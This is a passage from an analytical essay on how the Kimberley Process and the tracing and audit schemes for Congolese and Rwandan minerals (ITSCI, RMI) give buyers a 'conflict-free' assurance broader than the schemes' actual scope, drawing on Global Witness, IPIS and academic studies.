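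The civil society coalition had boycotted the meeting. In a statement published by Global Witness, the coalition said that the army was still deeply involved in mining and smuggling remained widespread. It argued that the participants had given up their main leverage because exports no longer depended on Zimbabwe following the work plan. Local monitors had also lost the official status that was supposed to protect them from arrest. The industry now had to deal with stockpiles worth hundreds of millions of dollars from the months of the worst violence.

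In the scheme's defense, it held up legal exports from Marange for more than two years, and Zimbabwe's government is unlikely to have accepted a work plan or a monitor without the threat of losing its legal buyers. But the participants lifted the restriction before the army had left. The industry's council told members in June to avoid Marange diamonds, then welcomed them in November. The November deal included more monitoring than Yamba's, and the council had objected in June to the lack of consensus. Even so, the diamonds came from the same fields, and soldiers were still there. The diamonds' reputation had improved much more than the conduct behind them, which is what the laundering charge alleges.

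### Two founders leave

Global Witness, whose 1998 report had helped to start the campaign, left the scheme in December 2011. Its exit statement named three failures: conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire, years of open rule-breaking by Venezuela, and Zimbabwe. Smillie, in *Some Thoughts On Global Witness, The Kimberley Process And All That*, recalls that by 2006 smugglers were taking all of Venezuela's diamonds out of the country, and that the scheme's participants accepted a false assurance that mining would stop. The failures in Côte d'Ivoire and Venezuela concerned rules that the scheme already had, and a broader definition of conflict diamonds would not have prevented them.

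Global Witness called the scheme "an accomplice to diamond laundering", meaning that dirty stones entered the legal trade and mixed with clean ones. This supports the charge that the scheme also launders reputations, since a company that sells the mixture can truthfully say that its diamonds came with certificates. The group's Annie Dunnebacke told the Daily Maverick that, at the height of the Zimbabwe crisis, a working group had spent its time arguing over whether to update the scheme's website. According to Allison's *Kimberley Process*, her larger complaint was that the companies that buy and sell the diamonds attend only as observers and have no duties. Global Witness wanted laws requiring companies to commission independent audits and publish regular reports.

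The other founding campaign group, IMPACT, announced that it was leaving at the end of the December 2017 plenary in Brisbane. "Consumers are being sold something that is not real," its director, Joanne Lebert, told the participants, according to IMPACT. The group objected to much more than the definition. IMPACT's *False Consumer Confidence in Diamonds* argues that the veto made punishment almost impossible, and that participants had expelled no country since the Republic of the Congo in 2004. They also rarely acted on the recommendations of their review visits. In 2012 the coalition had proposed a definition that included government officials, but the proposal failed for lack of consensus. South Africa, India, China and Russia were among the countries that blocked attempts to write human rights into the minimum standards.

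Relations between the coalition and some governments had also broken down. The coalition boycotted the United Arab Emirates' chairmanship in 2016 because it thought the country's import checks let in diamonds from conflict areas, and the chair and other governments publicly attacked the coalition. *'Blood diamond' agreement fails consumers, says NGO* (Sanderson, 2018) reports that IMPACT's exit left only one international campaign group in the scheme.

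The same IMPACT paper accepts the familiar figure of less than 1% for conflict diamonds, and adds that by 2017 only the Central African Republic still had any under the official definition. It also states that most conflict diamonds traded today benefit governments, private military companies and others not covered by that definition. These claims are consistent only because the first uses the official definition of "conflict diamond" and the second uses a broader one. A seller who honestly uses the official definition can therefore mislead shoppers who have the broader one in mind.

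### How a shop borrows the certificate

A jeweller never receives a Kimberley certificate but still benefits from its reputation. For example, a dealer in a trading hub might buy rough diamonds from Russia, Angola and Botswana and sort them by size and quality. The dealer could then export a parcel with a mixed-origin certificate. IPIS points out that trading hubs can issue these without limit and need not name the countries. Kimberley controls end once a factory imports the parcel and cuts the stones.

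From the factory onwards, the only assurance that a diamond is conflict-free is the statement each seller puts on its invoice under the World Diamond Council's System of Warranties. These invoices lead back to a certificate that names no country of origin, so the jeweller cannot tell a customer where the diamond came from, even if every seller was honest.

The council launched a revised System of Warranties in 2021 and gave the trade until 21 September 2026 to adopt it. The new declaration applies to every transaction in rough diamonds, polished diamonds and diamond jewellery, according to Nkomfe (2026), in *Diamond council reminds industry revised System of Warranties deadline is nearing*. The industry's promise therefore covers the whole route to the shop, although it builds on a government check that covers only the first part. IMPACT described the system in 2017 as voluntary self-regulation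 that could not guarantee a diamond's origin, though a written promise gives a buyer something to hold a seller to.

Critics say this arrangement gives shoppers false confidence. Lebert told the Financial Times that the public wrongly believed the problem was solved. But neither IMPACT's paper nor IPIS, which makes a similar complaint, cites a survey of buyers. This is a serious gap in their case, because whether the industry gets unearned credit depends on what its audience believes.

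Diamond sellers seem to think the scheme helps them. Ellah Muchemwa, who directs the African Diamond Producers Association, called it "an important part of consumer confidence" in JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"* (2025). India made "Confidence, Compliance and Credibility" the theme of its 2026 chairmanship. By that May, the coalition was warning against turning the scheme into a "branding tool" for natural diamonds, according to JewelleryNet's *KP pushes natural diamonds, draws civil society concerns* (2026).

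This suggests that sellers expect some credit, but it doesn't show how much they get or for what. A shopper who has never thought about where diamonds come from gives them none. A useful survey would ask people whether a shop could sell a diamond as conflict-free if soldiers had killed miners to get it. If most said no, the critics would have the evidence they now lack.

### Correct certificates, wrong impressions

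Russia's diamonds show how large the gap in the scheme's scope can be. The scheme counts only stones that fund rebel movements as conflict diamonds, so Russia, a participant, can truthfully certify its stones as conflict-free while it wages war on Ukraine, another participant. EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2025), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, says that Russia mines about a third of the world's diamonds and that the proceeds help pay for the war. Under the definition the EU wants, Russia's stones alone would raise conflict diamonds from a tiny share of world production to about a third.

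The participants have not even managed to discuss this. At the November 2024 plenary, Russia again used the consensus rules to block discussion of it, according to the UK government's *UK statement following Kimberley Process Plenary in Dubai* (2024).

The definition also leaves out mercenaries who are not allied with rebels. The Russian mercenary group Wagner trades in diamonds in the Central African Republic, and IPIS reports that these stones can receive conflict-free certificates without restriction. A buyer who knows that the scheme was created because armed groups were selling diamonds could easily assume that it excludes Wagner's.

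The country's other diamonds did fall within the definition, at least while rebels were earning money from them, but the scheme had trouble stopping those too. IMPACT cites an estimate by UN experts that smugglers took out about 140,000 carats, worth $24 million, between May 2013 and October 2014, a period mostly covered by the embargo. IPIS says participants intercepted only a handful of shipments from the two countries they ever embargoed, the Central African Republic and Côte d'Ivoire. Hundreds of thousands of carats of officially recognised conflict diamonds therefore reached the market.

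The participants readmitted the Central African Republic in full in November 2024. A year later, the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition told them in *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025) that embargoes without strong accompanying measures "fuel smuggling and violence instead of stopping them". This suggests that a better definition of conflict diamonds may not be enough. If shutting a country out of the legal trade pushes miners towards smugglers, a broader definition could make the certificate more accurate but leave more miners worse off. The coalition recognises this problem, and asks what would happen after the participants had identified a conflict diamond and who would ever let them identify one.

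### The attempts to widen the definition

Participants came close to a new definition in 2019, according to the World Diamond Council's president at the time, but their plenary in New Delhi ended without one. In 2022 the next president told them that failure was "not an option". According to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*, which recounts these attempts, the next apparent breakthrough came in May 2025, when the African Diamond Producers Association proposed new wording. In *Civil Society Questions the "Breakthrough"*, the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition credited the producers with keeping the debate alive but could not see where the breakthrough had occurred.

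The proposal, which reached the plenary in Dubai in November 2025, did not cover violence by governments. According to GJEPC's *World Diamond Council*, it would have added violence by militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private military and security companies and other non-state groups. It would also have covered "systematic or widespread violence", a phrase the coalition had promoted for more than eight years, and named mining communities among those the scheme should protect.

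The EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine refused to accept it for that reason. African producers refused to include state actors because they saw doing so as a threat to their sovereignty. The World Diamond Council's president, Feriel Zerouki, argued that treaties do not use the term "state actors" and that the scheme should follow the UN's language on non-state armed groups. Jaff Bamenjo, who then led the coalition, replied that Ukraine was also concerned about its sovereignty, because another member of the scheme was attacking it with the help of diamond money.

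The table applies the three definitions to the main cases. The entries are interpretations of the texts. Under any of the definitions, the participants would still have to agree unanimously that a case qualified.

| Diamonds that benefit | Official definition | 2025 proposal | With the EU's addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rebel army such as UNITA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wagner in the Central African Republic | No | Probably | Probably |
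| Zimbabwean soldiers at Marange in 2008 | No | No | Yes |
| The Russian state during its war on Ukraine | No | No | Yes |

The 2025 proposal would have done some good. Muchemwa observed that there are fewer rebel movements than twenty years ago, and that mercenaries and criminal gangs now endanger miners. The scheme's chair, Ahmed bin Sulayem of the United Arab Emirates, said that 30 countries, including every African one present, had backed the change, and asked why a small minority should "deny Africa the victory". The EU and the five other governments that refused the change gave up a real improvement because it was incomplete.

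But their refusal also makes sense given the risk of unearned credit. Sellers could have advertised a modern definition that covered widespread violence, and buyers would have had even more reason to think that it covered a massacre by soldiers. Whether to accept such a proposal depends on whether covering the extra groups matters more than the false impression it might strengthen. People who want to protect miners can reasonably disagree about that.

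Hans Merket, an IPIS researcher and member of the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition, told JCK that the attempt to agree on a new definition had been "a lost cause", because the EU would never accept one under which Russian diamonds still counted as conflict-free. Zerouki thought they had come "extremely close". The World Diamond Council blamed the failure on a few participants who "chose politics over people". The coalition disagreed, saying that vetoes had come from all sides and that many governments wanted the definition to cover violence by others but not their own.

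A year later the participants met again in New Delhi. On 30 November 2026 the council's new president, Ronnie VanderLinden, asked them to settle the matter that week instead of starting another cycle of talks. The meeting closed on 4 December with no new definition. According to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*, VanderLinden did not say who had prevented agreement and promised to raise the question with Ghana, which chairs the scheme in 2027. The coalition said that participants could not even agree on whether to acknowledge concerns about Russian diamonds.

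IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026) reports that the plenary did adopt four administrative decisions: two on money for the secretariat, one on what to do when there is no vice-chair, and one choosing Armenia as the next vice-chair. The monitoring group had also finished six reports on review visits. The scheme has 60 participants, so at six visits a year each would get one about every ten years. In 2025 the coalition complained that some countries had gone 10 to 15 years without a visit, and that too many visits had become "tick-box" exercises.

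### Whether the industry is the launderer

The last two plenaries don't fit the simplest version of the laundering charge, in which an industry designs a weak standard and then uses it to deflect criticism. The industry's council asked for a broader definition of conflict diamonds, and governments did not agree on one. Companies have no vote in the scheme. At Kinshasa in 2011, the EU proposed allowing exports of Marange diamonds.

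Governments have their own reasons for keeping the standard narrow. Some don't want outsiders judging their soldiers and police. Others have clean mines and benefit from comparison with countries where abuse occurs. The coalition argued in a statement on the reform talks, published by IPIS, that producers such as Botswana market their diamonds as free of abuse and so have little incentive to help prevent it elsewhere.

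Government and industry can also overlap. At Marange, Zimbabwe's state mining corporation was a partner in Mbada, one of the first two companies cleared to export, and Mbada's shareholders included a retired air vice-marshal, according to Human Rights Watch. The government was therefore certifying diamonds mined by a business in which it had a stake, on a field its own army had seized, which made it at least as much a launderer as any jeweller.

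None of this clears the industry. The definition it supported in 2025 would still have let Marange diamonds through. After the 2011 decision, the industry's council declared the scheme "effective, resilient and viable" in a statement carried by The Retail Jeweler (2011). By Smillie's account, the industry had given most of the coalition's reform proposals little or only lukewarm support. The industry also risks little by asking for a reform that needs unanimous consent, even if the request is sincere. Companies can do more on their own. A retailer doesn't need any government's vote to refuse mixed-origin parcels, pay for an independent audit or tell customers that "conflict-free" refers only to rebels.

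Governments keep the definition of conflict diamonds narrow, and sellers profit from a phrase that sounds broad. Neither group has to deceive anyone deliberately. One remedy is for retailers to correct the misleading phrase, which they can do long before 60 participants agree on a new definition.

### The case for staying

The remaining members of the coalition do little to defend the scheme. They stay because it lets them present reports from mining areas to governments, and because they regard review visits as the only way to check whether a country keeps its commitments. In its 2025 statement, the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition promised to keep working "inside and outside" the scheme and complained that some participants were trying to limit its role. If the coalition left, the meetings would lose their most persistent critics, and governments hostile to it would find the meetings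 easier to manage. But its presence also lets participants describe the scheme as a partnership with civil society, which lends some of the coalition's credibility to certificates it considers unreliable.

Smillie accepted the weak agreement of 2002 in the hope that monitoring would improve, and for a time it did. He had left by mid-2009 because he could no longer tolerate what he called the hypocrisy and inaction. When Global Witness also left, he wrote that the scheme had become "a laughing stock" as a regulator. He said the governments of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Angola, Liberia and Sierra Leone could not trace the origin of as much as half of their exports.

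Yet Smillie disputed only the word "outdated" in Global Witness's criticism. He thought the scheme was ineffective but the problem it addressed was as pressing as ever. He believed the scheme could still work if participants gave up the veto, published their monitoring reports, and introduced independent monitors and graduated penalties. If it did not reform, he predicted, something "probably much more draconian" would replace it. Fifteen years later, the veto remains and nothing has replaced the scheme, which counts against both his forecast and the hope that the threat of replacement would force governments to act.

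In a more confident defence at the UN General Assembly, Bin Sulayem (2026) admitted that the failure to agree on a definition was regrettable, but said that the scheme still plays a critical role in separating diamonds from armed conflict. The fall in battles around river diamonds gives this claim some support. Bin Sulayem also pointed to a pilot of digital certificates. These may make forgery harder, but they do not address the problems in Marange or Russia, which were not caused by forgery.

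By 2025 the groups that had stayed in the Kimberley Process and those that had left largely agreed. The coalition, IPIS and IMPACT all signed a critique that advised governments not to copy the Kimberley model for other minerals. They preferred due diligence, which requires companies to look for abuses in their own supply chains and act on what they find, backed by independent audits and laws. IPIS and its partners conceded that progress with this approach had been uneven and at times disappointing.

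## Conflict-free minerals from Congo and Rwanda

Due diligence, which the Kimberley critics recommended for other minerals, has had a fifteen-year trial in eastern Congo and Rwanda. Armed groups there earn money from gold and from the ores of tin, tantalum and tungsten. Tantalum comes from an ore called coltan and goes into the capacitors of phones, laptops and cars. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, drew up due diligence guidance for these minerals. Global Witness, which left the Kimberley Process in 2011, contributed to the guidance and has since become a leading critic of the schemes that apply it.

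Much of the pressure came from American law. In July 2010, section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act required companies registered with the US financial regulator to disclose what they had done to avoid minerals that fund armed groups in Congo. Many stopped buying from the region. The Congolese government banned small-scale mining at about the same time, and miners had to sell to smugglers for less. Congolese ore could return to the legal market only if someone vouched that it had not funded armed groups.

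### Mines, bags and smelters

Three systems now do this, and people often confuse them. One is a mine inspection system that the International Conference on the Great Lakes Region, a body formed by Congo and several neighbouring governments, adopted in 2011. Inspectors visit a small mine, look for armed men, read the records and interview miners. A green rating lets the mine sell to official exporters. A yellow rating also allows sales, but inspectors return after six months. A red rating bars official sales for at least six months. Government officials choose which mines to inspect, and owners cannot volunteer.

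ITSCI, the International Tin Supply Chain Initiative, which two industry associations launched in 2009, tracks bags of tin, tantalum and tungsten ore. State agents attach a numbered tag to each bag, and ITSCI's field staff record incidents, such as a mine that appears to produce more than it could. Industry ran the scheme until a separate non-profit took over in May 2026, so it is a hybrid mainly because it relies on state agents.

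The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI) audits the smelters that turn ore into metal. Smelters are few, and each mixes ore from many mines, so the RMI (2026) calls them the "pinch point" of the supply chain. Auditors examine how a smelter checks its suppliers. Smelters that pass go on a public list, which manufacturers consult.

A phone maker may therefore rely on a smelter's audit, the smelter on a tag, and the tag on a state agent at a mine hundreds of kilometres from the nearest auditor.

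### Less violence near the mine, more farther away

The best evidence on conduct comes from mine inspections. Chang and Christensen (2024), in *Can Audits Shift the Battleground?*, studied small gold mines in eastern Congo because earlier schemes for the other minerals would have confounded the comparison. They count a mine as certified from its first inspection, whatever the result, though more than 80% of the gold mines received a green rating immediately. Their sample includes 135 first inspections between 2011 and 2019. They compared violence around these mines, before and after inspection, with violence around uninspected mines in the same territory.

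| Distance from the mine | Change in the yearly chance of any conflict | Change in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 km | −8.4 points | −18.4% |
| 10–25 km | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| 25–50 km | +1.9 points | +8.6% |
| 50–75 km | +5.1 points | +20.3% |
| Whole area, 0–75 km | Close to zero | Close to zero |

Before any adjustment, 27.1% of gold mines had a conflict within 10 kilometres in an average year, so a fall of 8.4 points removes nearly a third of the risk. The fall grew to about 13 points by the third year, and Chang and Christensen still found a fall when they changed the sample and the method. Deaths also fell, which matters because people near a certified mine have a financial reason to keep minor violence out of the news, but killings are harder to hide.

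The evidence for displacement is good but less solid. Only one increase in the table, the 5.1 points at 50–75 kilometres, is statistically significant. The points also can't be added up across distances, because the ring from 50 to 75 kilometres covers about 31 times the area of the inner circle. An area that large sees some fighting in many years anyway, so a yes-or-no measure can change only a little. The count of deaths avoids that problem and also shows no overall fall, but it is imprecise. Chang and Christensen also compared whole territories and found no sign that those with more certified mines had become more peaceful.

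Displacement also complicates the local result. If fighters moved from certified mines to uncertified ones in the same territory, which serve as the comparison group, part of the 8.4 points could reflect a rise in violence at the uncertified mines.

By contrast, battles fell in Africa's diamond areas without rising around gold deposits. One possible reason for the difference is that Kimberley rules apply to every diamond field in a country, while Congolese inspectors made first visits to only about 2% of known mines each year. Groups that wanted to fight or loot could still do so at many uninspected sites.

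### Why an armed group would protect a certified mine

Chang and Christensen attribute the pattern to the incentives of armed groups that stay in one area. Such a group can either loot a mine or guard it, keep order and collect a tax. Both break the certification rules, but inspectors can spot looting much more easily than a tax.

Suppose a mine's yearly gold sells for $100,000 through official buyers or $70,000 through smugglers, and the local armed group takes a fifth. Access to official buyers is worth an extra $6,000 a year to the group. At a mine with a 2% chance of inspection, perfectly concealing the group's involvement would be worth only about $120 a year. After the first visit, inspectors return at least annually, so concealment is worth the full $6,000. The group now has good reason to guard the mine, keep looters away and collect its tax quietly. If its number of fighters is limited,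 it has to move some from elsewhere to do this.

Two details support this account. Violence by armed groups fell near certified mines, while riots and protests did not. This violence also fell after yellow and red ratings, but not after "blue" ones. Inspectors give a blue rating when they cannot gather enough information, and they probably never return afterwards. The prospect of another visit therefore seems to matter more than the last rating.

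However, Chang and Christensen measured violence, not payments to armed groups. They cite a 2019 survey by Jaillon and colleagues that found armed groups at 10% of certified mines and 40% of uncertified ones. Some groups may have left certified mines, some may have learned to stay out of sight, and officials may have picked calmer mines to certify. Chang and Christensen found that officials favoured provinces where conflict had recently fallen, but did not choose individual mines within them by recent trends.

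Conditions do improve for people who live beside a certified mine, even if a militia is responsible. But a buyer who thinks certified gold has made Congo more peaceful gives the scheme credit it hasn't earned. Chang and Christensen found a similar but much weaker pattern around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, so the gold result doesn't apply directly to those minerals.

### The tags at Nzibira

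In April 2022 Global Witness published *The ITSCI Laundromat*, which accused the tagging scheme of passing off ore from unapproved mines as legitimate. Global Witness researchers spent six months of 2021 in the Congolese provinces of North and South Kivu and interviewed more than 90 people, according to Mongabay's *Scheme to stop conflict minerals fails to end child labor in DRC* (2022). They compared their findings with those of the UN and other groups.

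Global Witness's clearest case was Nzibira, a trading town that supplied about 10% of the minerals ITSCI cleared for export from South Kivu. In early 2021 agents tagged 83 tonnes there, but the area's validated mines, those the government had rated green, had produced less than a fifth of that. Miners, officials and traders said most of the rest came from other mines in the wider area, including some that militias occupied and at least one where children regularly worked. Max Impact, a Congolese group that audited Nzibira for ITSCI in 2016, had already found that the validated mines could not be producing so much. Global Witness documented similar problems at another 10 places, according to Global Trade Review's *Conflict minerals due diligence scheme failing in Africa, group warns*.

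ITSCI (2022) replied that the missing tonnage came from a false comparison, because Global Witness had counted the output of only about seven of the roughly 25 mines in ITSCI's system around Nzibira. It added that all the green ratings had expired and that it relied on its own checks by 120 permanent field staff. It considered one of the militia-linked routes less likely than others, and said it had admitted another group of mines after the army made the area safer.

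Global Witness's *ITSCI is unwilling to address its failures* (2022) replied that Congolese officials in practice let a mine keep its green rating after the year is up, and that ITSCI had not explained the legal basis for admitting mines on its own assessment.

So the finding that more than four-fifths of the ore came from elsewhere refers to ore without a government rating. Nobody knows how much of that ore funded militias, and people who quote the figure as a share of conflict minerals overstate the finding. Yet ITSCI's defence also shows that a bag could be tagged even if no government inspector had given its mine a green rating. Readers of Global Trade Review, which called ITSCI a "certification scheme" for ore from approved sites, would have been unlikely to guess this.

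### Coltan from Rubaya

The harder test came when rebels captured the coltan mines around Rubaya, in North Kivu, which supply about 15% of the world's tantalum. M23, a rebel movement that Rwanda's army supports, seized the roads around the mines in late 2023 and the mines themselves by April 2024. UN experts estimated that M23 collected $800,000 a month in taxes on the coltan. ITSCI had stopped tagging in Rubaya in December 2023, as the OECD guidance required. Traders then carried the ore across the border to Rwanda, where tags were still available.

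Global Witness' *Who buys Rwanda’s smuggled coltan?* (2026) draws on a year of research, customs data and interviews with more than 70 people. Seven companies exported almost 85% of Rwanda's coltan between January 2023 and September 2025. Traders told Global Witness that at least five of the seven had bought coltan from Rubaya. When a researcher posed as a trader selling Rubaya coltan, two exporters offered to buy it and help get it across the border.

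Four traders said their smuggled coltan received ITSCI tags. One said the exporter attached them in Kigali, Rwanda's capital, although only state officials may do so. Another said he could telephone the mining authorities and get as many tags as he needed. ITSCI denies that agents have unlimited tags and says it hands them out every two weeks according to what each mine could plausibly produce. But if someone has exaggerated a mine's output, its agents will have spare tags.

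Anonymous smugglers' accounts may be unreliable, so physical and market evidence is useful. Global Witness saw a laboratory report on a sample with more than 41% tantalum, far above what is typical of Rwandan ore. Rwanda's official coltan exports rose from 1,046 tonnes in 2021 to 2,743 in 2025. Rwanda has its own coltan mines, and ITSCI points to documented investment in them. But Argus Media (2026) reported that tantalite prices in Rwanda jumped when a landslide stopped work at Rubaya, in Congo, in January 2026. Prices would probably not have risen so quickly unless traders in Rwanda depended on Congolese ore.

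The amount of smuggled coltan that ITSCI tagged is less certain. UN experts estimated that more than 120 tonnes a month entered Rwanda between May and October 2024. At that rate, about 960 tonnes would have arrived from May to December, but ITSCI's tagged exports grew by only about 330 tonnes in 2024. ITSCI cites this gap as a reason to doubt the UN estimate. Global Witness replies that smuggling was already heavy before M23 took the mines, so the 2023 figure was inflated too, and it suspects that some ore left Rwanda unrecorded. Both explanations are plausible, so the tonnages alone cannot show that ITSCI tagged most of the Rubaya coltan. The evidence for that charge is mainly the traders' accounts.

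German government scientists developed a chemical "fingerprint" test that could resolve much of the uncertainty about where ore was mined by analyzing its composition. An expert told Global Witness that Rwanda has repeatedly refused to use the test and has questioned its reliability.

### How eight smelters passed

Global Witness identified eight smelters that processed most of Rwanda's coltan: six in China, one in Kazakhstan and one in Thailand. All eight passed RMI audits in 2024 and 2025. All but one of the audits covered at least part of the period when M23 held Rubaya. Global Witness traced shipments through intermediate traders and concluded that at least four of the smelters had probably processed Rubaya coltan. Several smelters denied buying ore linked to conflict.

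An auditor can do honest work and still miss smuggled ore. Suppose a mine produces 10 tonnes a month but its papers show 24, sold in eight-tonne lots to three smelters. Each smelter's auditor sees eight tonnes from a mine that can produce 10, and finds nothing wrong. The fraud is visible only to someone who adds up the three lots, and smelters and their auditors usually don't know who else buys from a mine, or how much.

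A smelter that buys from a high-risk area must show full traceability from mine to export and an on-the-ground assessment, according to the Responsible Minerals Initiative's *RMI Update on ITSCI Recognition and Great Lakes Region Due Diligence*. But traceability papers can't establish the ore's origin if someone tagged it after it had crossed a border. Two of the audit reports indicated that the smelter bought nothing from high-risk areas, although trade data showed purchases from Rwanda in the period.

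The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI) called the criticism unfounded. It replied that ore can be stored for a long time, in at least one case for more than 12 months, so a shipment from 2024 might not be reviewed until 2026. It also said that many of Global Witness's data points predated the escalation of the conflict. These points could explain some of the passes, but they are a poor defence of the public list, because a manufacturer who looks up a smelter wants to know about the metal on sale now. In its *RMI Statement Regarding Global Witness Report on Coltan* (2026), the RMI acknowledged "serious incentives" to subvert the formal trade and listed the training, guidance and quality checks it had added over the past three years.

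Audits in China face a further difficulty. Fehling's *Official Statement* describes concerns over Chinese counter-sanctions involving the Responsible Business Alliance, with which the RMI is associated. The RMI has adopted interim measures for its assessments of Chinese facilities.

### ITSCI's defence

ITSCI's main reply is that its critics judge it by a promise it never made. It traces minerals but does not certify them. It also reports risks and helps companies carry out their own due diligence, for which the companies remain responsible. It argues that risks are normal in a war zone, and that a scheme that finds and publishes them is doing its job. It made the same argument in 2022, just after reporting 1,325 incidents for 2021, 876 of which involved tags, plausibility and other chain-of-custody problems.

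ITSCI has also acted against members. It suspended four of the exporters that Global Witness named and a fifth that Global Witness did not, and opened high-level incidents against three more. In 2025 it logged 184 incidents over plausibility and the misuse of tags, 44 of them high-risk. Global Witness gives 70, citing a letter from ITSCI in January 2026, and neither side explains the difference. A high count could result from widespread fraud or from alert staff, so it is weak evidence of either.

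ITSCI reinstated one suspended exporter after three months and another after a few days. Global Witness also objects that ITSCI did not suspend Kanzamin, a company that an employee and four traders linked to Rubaya. ITSCI says it needs evidence of a due diligence failure before it can suspend a member. Kanzamin did not respond to Global Witness.

ITSCI adds that Global Witness identified no particular shipment that had financed conflict. That is largely true, but few outsiders could identify one. Traders mix Congolese and Rwandan ore, Rwanda won't use the fingerprint test, and ITSCI itself declined to give Global Witness figures for individual mines and transactions, citing confidentiality.

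Under OECD guidance, companies should withdraw from a supplier where there is a reasonable risk of links to armed groups, and otherwise stay and reduce the risks. ITSCI's strongest argument is that a general withdrawal from Rwanda would punish miners who have nothing to do with M23 and leave the causes of the war untouched. The boycott after Dodd-Frank supports the point about miners, since it pushed them towards smugglers and lower prices. It is less clear whether the boycott also increased violence. Earlier studies tended to find more conflict around gold mines after the law passed, but Chang and Christensen, using more detailed data, found no significant change.

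But ITSCI overstates what Global Witness asked for. Global Witness told companies to stop buying Rwandan coltan until M23 leaves Rubaya, unless they directly check its origin and grade before export. Companies could therefore still buy from a Rwandan mine without relying on the tags, if its papers were accurate and the ore matched its geology. This exception may be hard to use, especially for small mines that cannot pay for tests, and to that extent ITSCI's warning is valid.

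### How buyers use a pass

The Kimberley critics lacked evidence about what shoppers believe. Here the audience is mostly companies, and several have said in writing what they rely on. Samsung told Global Witness that it had no concerns about its dealings with a Chinese smelter, citing the smelter's RMI audit. Ericsson replied that the smelters in question had passed, though it promised to review the cases. A trading company in the United Arab Emirates defended its Rwandan supplier by citing the supplier's ITSCI membership and monitoring.

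Yet, as ITSCI points out, the RMI's own standard says that an audit does not "determine that material at the auditee is conflict-free". Even specialists miss this. Argus Media's *Ta, W consumers curb buying on ITSCI, RMI dispute* (2024) told metal traders that the RMI audits smelters to verify that their supply chains are conflict-free. It also reported that some buyers had stopped purchasing from the region because the RMI did not recognise ITSCI. If those buyers had treated the schemes only as information for their own checks, the loss of RMI recognition would have mattered much less.

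Regulators add to the scheme's credibility. In 2025 the European Commission recognised the Responsible Minerals Initiative's (RMI) smelter audits under the EU's conflict minerals rules, so importers can cite them as evidence that they have met their obligations. The RMI's *RMI RMAP is First Scheme Recognized by European Commission* called this "a practical compliance tool for EU importers". A company that privately doubts its tantalum is conflict-free may still value the audit because it helps satisfy the law.

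Apple says it told its suppliers' smelters to suspend purchases from Congo and Rwanda because it feared that industry certification could no longer meet due diligence requirements. Global Witness doubts that Apple can avoid the region's coltan, because smelters mix their ore.

ITSCI's disclaimer is therefore accurate, and repeating it to buyers is useful. But the scope gap remains as long as companies answer questions about conflict by naming a scheme. Buyers, and regulators who accept that answer, are more responsible for this than ITSCI is. ITSCI itself argues that outside "recognition" can weaken companies' sense that the duty is theirs.

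### Moving to a rival scheme

Rwandan law requires exporters to have their minerals traced, but they don't have to use ITSCI. The main alternative is Better Mining, run by SLR Consulting, and some exporters have set up their own tracing schemes. None of these alternatives has to enforce a suspension from ITSCI.

According to Global Witness, ITSCI suspended the exporter Philbert Trading Minerals in November 2025, and Better Mining started working with it the same month. Space Mining had joined Better Mining in March 2025, seven months before ITSCI suspended it. Traders said both bought Rubaya coltan during the year. Sunrise Metal Company, suspended in April 2025, later applied to Better Mining, which says it has made no decision and issued no tags to the company. But as Sunrise stopped exporting, a new company with the same address began selling to three of Sunrise's former customers, and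 Better Mining started working with the new company. None of these exporters replied to Global Witness.

Better Mining denies tagging conflict coltan. It says that it screens companies, monitors sites, controls its tags and undergoes third-party audits, and that Global Witness has not shown that any conflict ore entered its system.

A dispute between ITSCI and the RMI gave exporters on bad terms with ITSCI a further reason to switch to another scheme. When the RMI recognises a tracing scheme, smelters can more easily pass an audit with that scheme's ore. ITSCI paused its application for recognition in December 2023, and in July 2024 the RMI refused to consider it for at least another year. The RMI gave sensible reasons, saying that ITSCI had not accepted all its terms, that the 2022 assessment of ITSCI had included no visits to high-risk mines in Congo, and that ITSCI had given limited answers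 about how it was handling the escalating war. ITSCI (2024) called it "extremely concerning and unfair" that the RMI continued to recognise other schemes.

The effect shows up in the trade figures, in tonnes of coltan.

| Year | Rwanda's official exports | Traced by ITSCI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,070 | 2,021 | 49 |
| 2024 | 2,384 | 2,354 | 30 |
| 2025 | 2,743 | 2,038 | 705 |

In 2025 ITSCI's tonnage fell while Rwanda's exports rose, and about a quarter of the official trade went through other systems. The real share may be larger, since other countries recorded imports of 3,264 tonnes from Rwanda that year. ITSCI used to trace nearly all of Rwanda's coltan, but its suspensions and incident reports now cover less of the trade. Nobody has shown that the ore outside ITSCI is more closely linked to conflict.

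Suspension still has some effect. According to trade data, another exporter, African Panther Resources, shipped no coltan from its suspension in March 2025 until the end of the year, even though ITSCI had reinstated it before then. A firm that loses its tags may also lose customers, at least until it joins another scheme or changes its name.

Competition between schemes makes it harder for any of them to be strict, because a company expelled from one can join another. Openness also exposes a scheme to criticism. ITSCI publishes its members and incidents, and Global Witness drew heavily on those records to criticise it. Better Mining publishes neither its members nor the risks it finds, so outsiders have much less to use against it. ITSCI is right to complain about this, since a scheme that hides its problems can look better than one that reports them.

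Competition could raise standards instead if buyers rewarded the stricter scheme. Global Witness thinks that a good rival to ITSCI could help. It has long accused ITSCI of using unfair means to protect a near monopoly, which ITSCI denies. But buyers would need to know which scheme was stricter. Global Witness wants Better Mining to name its members and report incidents, and wants both schemes to publish each mine's output, which would let anyone do the calculation that the smelters' auditors cannot. ITSCI objects that the OECD guidance protects commercial secrets. Civil society groups have also asked the RMI to be more open, in Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Responsible Minerals Initiative Re. Advancing Transparency* (2026).

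An easier remedy would be for each scheme to refuse any company suspended by another scheme until it has investigated the reasons for the suspension itself. The RMI could have made this a condition of recognition, but ITSCI says the RMI is now ending its recognition programme. Smelters would then have to judge for themselves whose tags to trust.

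## ICoCA membership for private security companies

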